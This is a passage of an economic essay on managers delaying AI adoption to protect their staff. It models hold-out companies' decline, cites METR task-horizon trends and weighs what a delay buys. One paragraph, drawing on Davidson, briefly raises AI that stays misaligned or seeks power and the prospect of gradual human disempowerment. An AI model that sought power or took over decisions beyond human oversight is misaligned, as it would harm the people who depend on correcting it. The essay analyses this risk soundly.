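Hold-outs can also disappear without losing a single customer. A new chief executive may order what the last one tolerated, or a buyer may install the AI system the week after the purchase. If hold-outs switch at a steady rate of 10% a year and there is no competition at all, their share after *t* years is

90% × exp(−0.1*t*),

which reaches 10% after about 22 years. The 10% is an assumption, and it means that the average hold-out waits ten years before someone changes its policy. If half of the new leaders turn out to be as attached to their staff as the old ones, the rate drops to 5% and the fall takes 44 years.

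The table shows how many years the hold-outs' share would take to fall from 90% to 10%. The last column combines weak competition with the 10% rate of switching.

| Rivals' advantage, *g* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.4 | *k* = 0.08 | *k* = 0.08 and 10% switch each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 110 | 550 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 22 | 110 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 27 | 11 |

When competition is weak, switching accounts for nearly all of the change. This gives some support to the view that owners will override managers, but for a different reason from the one its supporters usually stress. A hold-out could be safe from its rivals for a century and still get new leadership within ten years. The same applies to a government office, which has no rivals but does get new ministers.

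Replacing the chief executive may end the delay if he was resisting because he liked having a large staff. But if forty department heads are each quietly stalling, they will still be there under his successor.

### What AI does in two years

How much a delay of this length matters depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work.

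At that rate, task horizons would double 6.7 times in two years, about a hundredfold increase. If models can handle a 27-hour task today, in two years they would be able to handle a 2,700-hour task, which is more than a year of full-time work. If the finance head delayed for the four years until her retirement, horizons would grow about ten-thousandfold.

The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time is also accurate to within 10%, time horizons would grow between about 67-fold and 170-fold in two years. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

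Whether benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work is much less clear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33, or about five doublings, real work would be only about 18 months behind the benchmark. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, a two-year delay would span considerably less than a hundredfold improvement in useful ability.

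A longer task horizon also doesn't translate directly into a productivity advantage. The finance department's forty people cost $4 million a year, so a $500,000 system can save at most $3.5 million there, however capable it becomes. That is 0.7% of the company's sales, up from 0.5%. Better AI adds more to *g* by spreading to other departments and letting rivals design products or answer customers in ways the hold-out can't match.

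As that happens, holding out becomes harder. Suppose *k* is 0.4 and the rivals' advantage starts at 0.1. If the advantage stayed at 0.1, the hold-outs would take 110 years to fall to a tenth of the industry's output. If it rose by 0.1 each year, they would take 14 years. In the second case, they would still have 82% of the output after five years, and an observer at that point could easily conclude that managers had resisted successfully. Their share would then fall to 45% by the tenth year and to a tenth within four more.

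Internal pressure also grows as AI improves, because delay costs the company more. An owner who would not quarrel with his managers over a delay that costs 0.5% of sales may do so over one that costs 10%, and so may the board or a fund that has been buying the company's shares. A delay that depends on somebody tolerating its cost therefore becomes harder to sustain, even if managers remain just as attached to their staff.

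### Delays that add up and delays that overlap

Status is only one source of delay, and sometimes it doesn't add to the total. Suppose the company's bank won't accept payments released by an AI system for another three years. If the finance head stalls for two of those years, the handover of payments happens no later than if she had been enthusiastic. But if the company needs two years to rebuild its software and nobody can start until she agrees, the rebuild finishes after four years instead of two.

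Much of the work of adopting a new technology is of this second kind. Chatterji and colleagues note that companies usually need many years to build the know-how and new ways of working that a technology requires. They can't build these while a manager is still asking for another pilot project. AT&T needed decades to rework its operations around mechanical switches, and a reluctant manager at the start could have made that take even longer.

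AI may shorten the rebuilding. An experienced clerk's judgment is hard to put into words, so every company has to train its own clerks. An AI model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and Chatterji and colleagues note that this knowledge transfers easily between machines. They also suggest that AI agents might build up the knowledge they need to coordinate with one another. A late adopter could then copy in months what the first companies took years to develop.

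This makes delay less harmful in one way to a company that holds out, since it can catch up quickly once it decides to. Less of the delay also remains afterward. If managers hold a company back for five years and it then catches up in one, people will have kept making its decisions for five or six years. With mechanical switches, the company would still have been rebuilding after all those managers had retired.

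### What the time is worth

Managers who protect their clerks delay the adoption of AI but not its development. During the delay, capable systems exist but fewer organizations depend on them than otherwise would. People disagree about whether such a delay is useful.

One argument for a delay is that it makes mistakes easier to reverse. While the finance department still has people who know the work, the company can switch off a faulty system and pay its suppliers by hand the next day. Once those people have left, it may have to live with the fault. During a delay, legislators can also ask working credit managers which decisions need a person, and legislators have more reason to listen while the government still depends on taxes from wages.

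A delay could also give safety research more time. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects AI systems to do much of the work on alignment, far faster than people could, over the years in which gradual disempowerment unfolds. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because systems aligned well enough to help would make their successors better, while worse ones would pose the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. If AI does improve its successors in this way, a company that hands over its decisions five years later would hand them to more trustworthy systems. If AI seeks power instead, the delay would at least leave dangerous systems in charge of fewer payments.

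Davidson himself suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until later, because he expects people to understand it better once it is under way. That is reasonable if the change stays gradual and is visible early, but managers' resistance could make both less likely.

A company that adopts a weak system today will probably start with simple invoices and have plenty of staff to notice errors. A company that waits until AI can run the whole finance department may hand over everything at once, to a system it has never supervised. Staff also suffer less if thirty jobs disappear through retirement over a decade than if forty disappear in one month, especially if every other company is cutting its finance department at the same time. Politicians have little reason to prepare as long as few people have lost work or been harmed by a bad decision.

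Law develops slowly. The European Union's restrictions on automated decisions had been in force for five and a half years when its highest court ruled on credit scores. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, would double more than eighteen times in that period. A two-year delay therefore helps mainly if the law is already nearly finished. Legislators also don't always use extra time to protect human decisions, as Britain's looser rules show.

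The value of a delay therefore depends on how the managers use it. Suppose the finance head installs the system but, for two years, only lets it make recommendations, while her clerks decide each case first and record where they disagree with it. Her company then knows which kinds of invoice the system gets wrong, and a regulator could ask to see the record. If she refuses to buy the system, the company keeps its experienced staff but learns nothing about the AI that will replace them.
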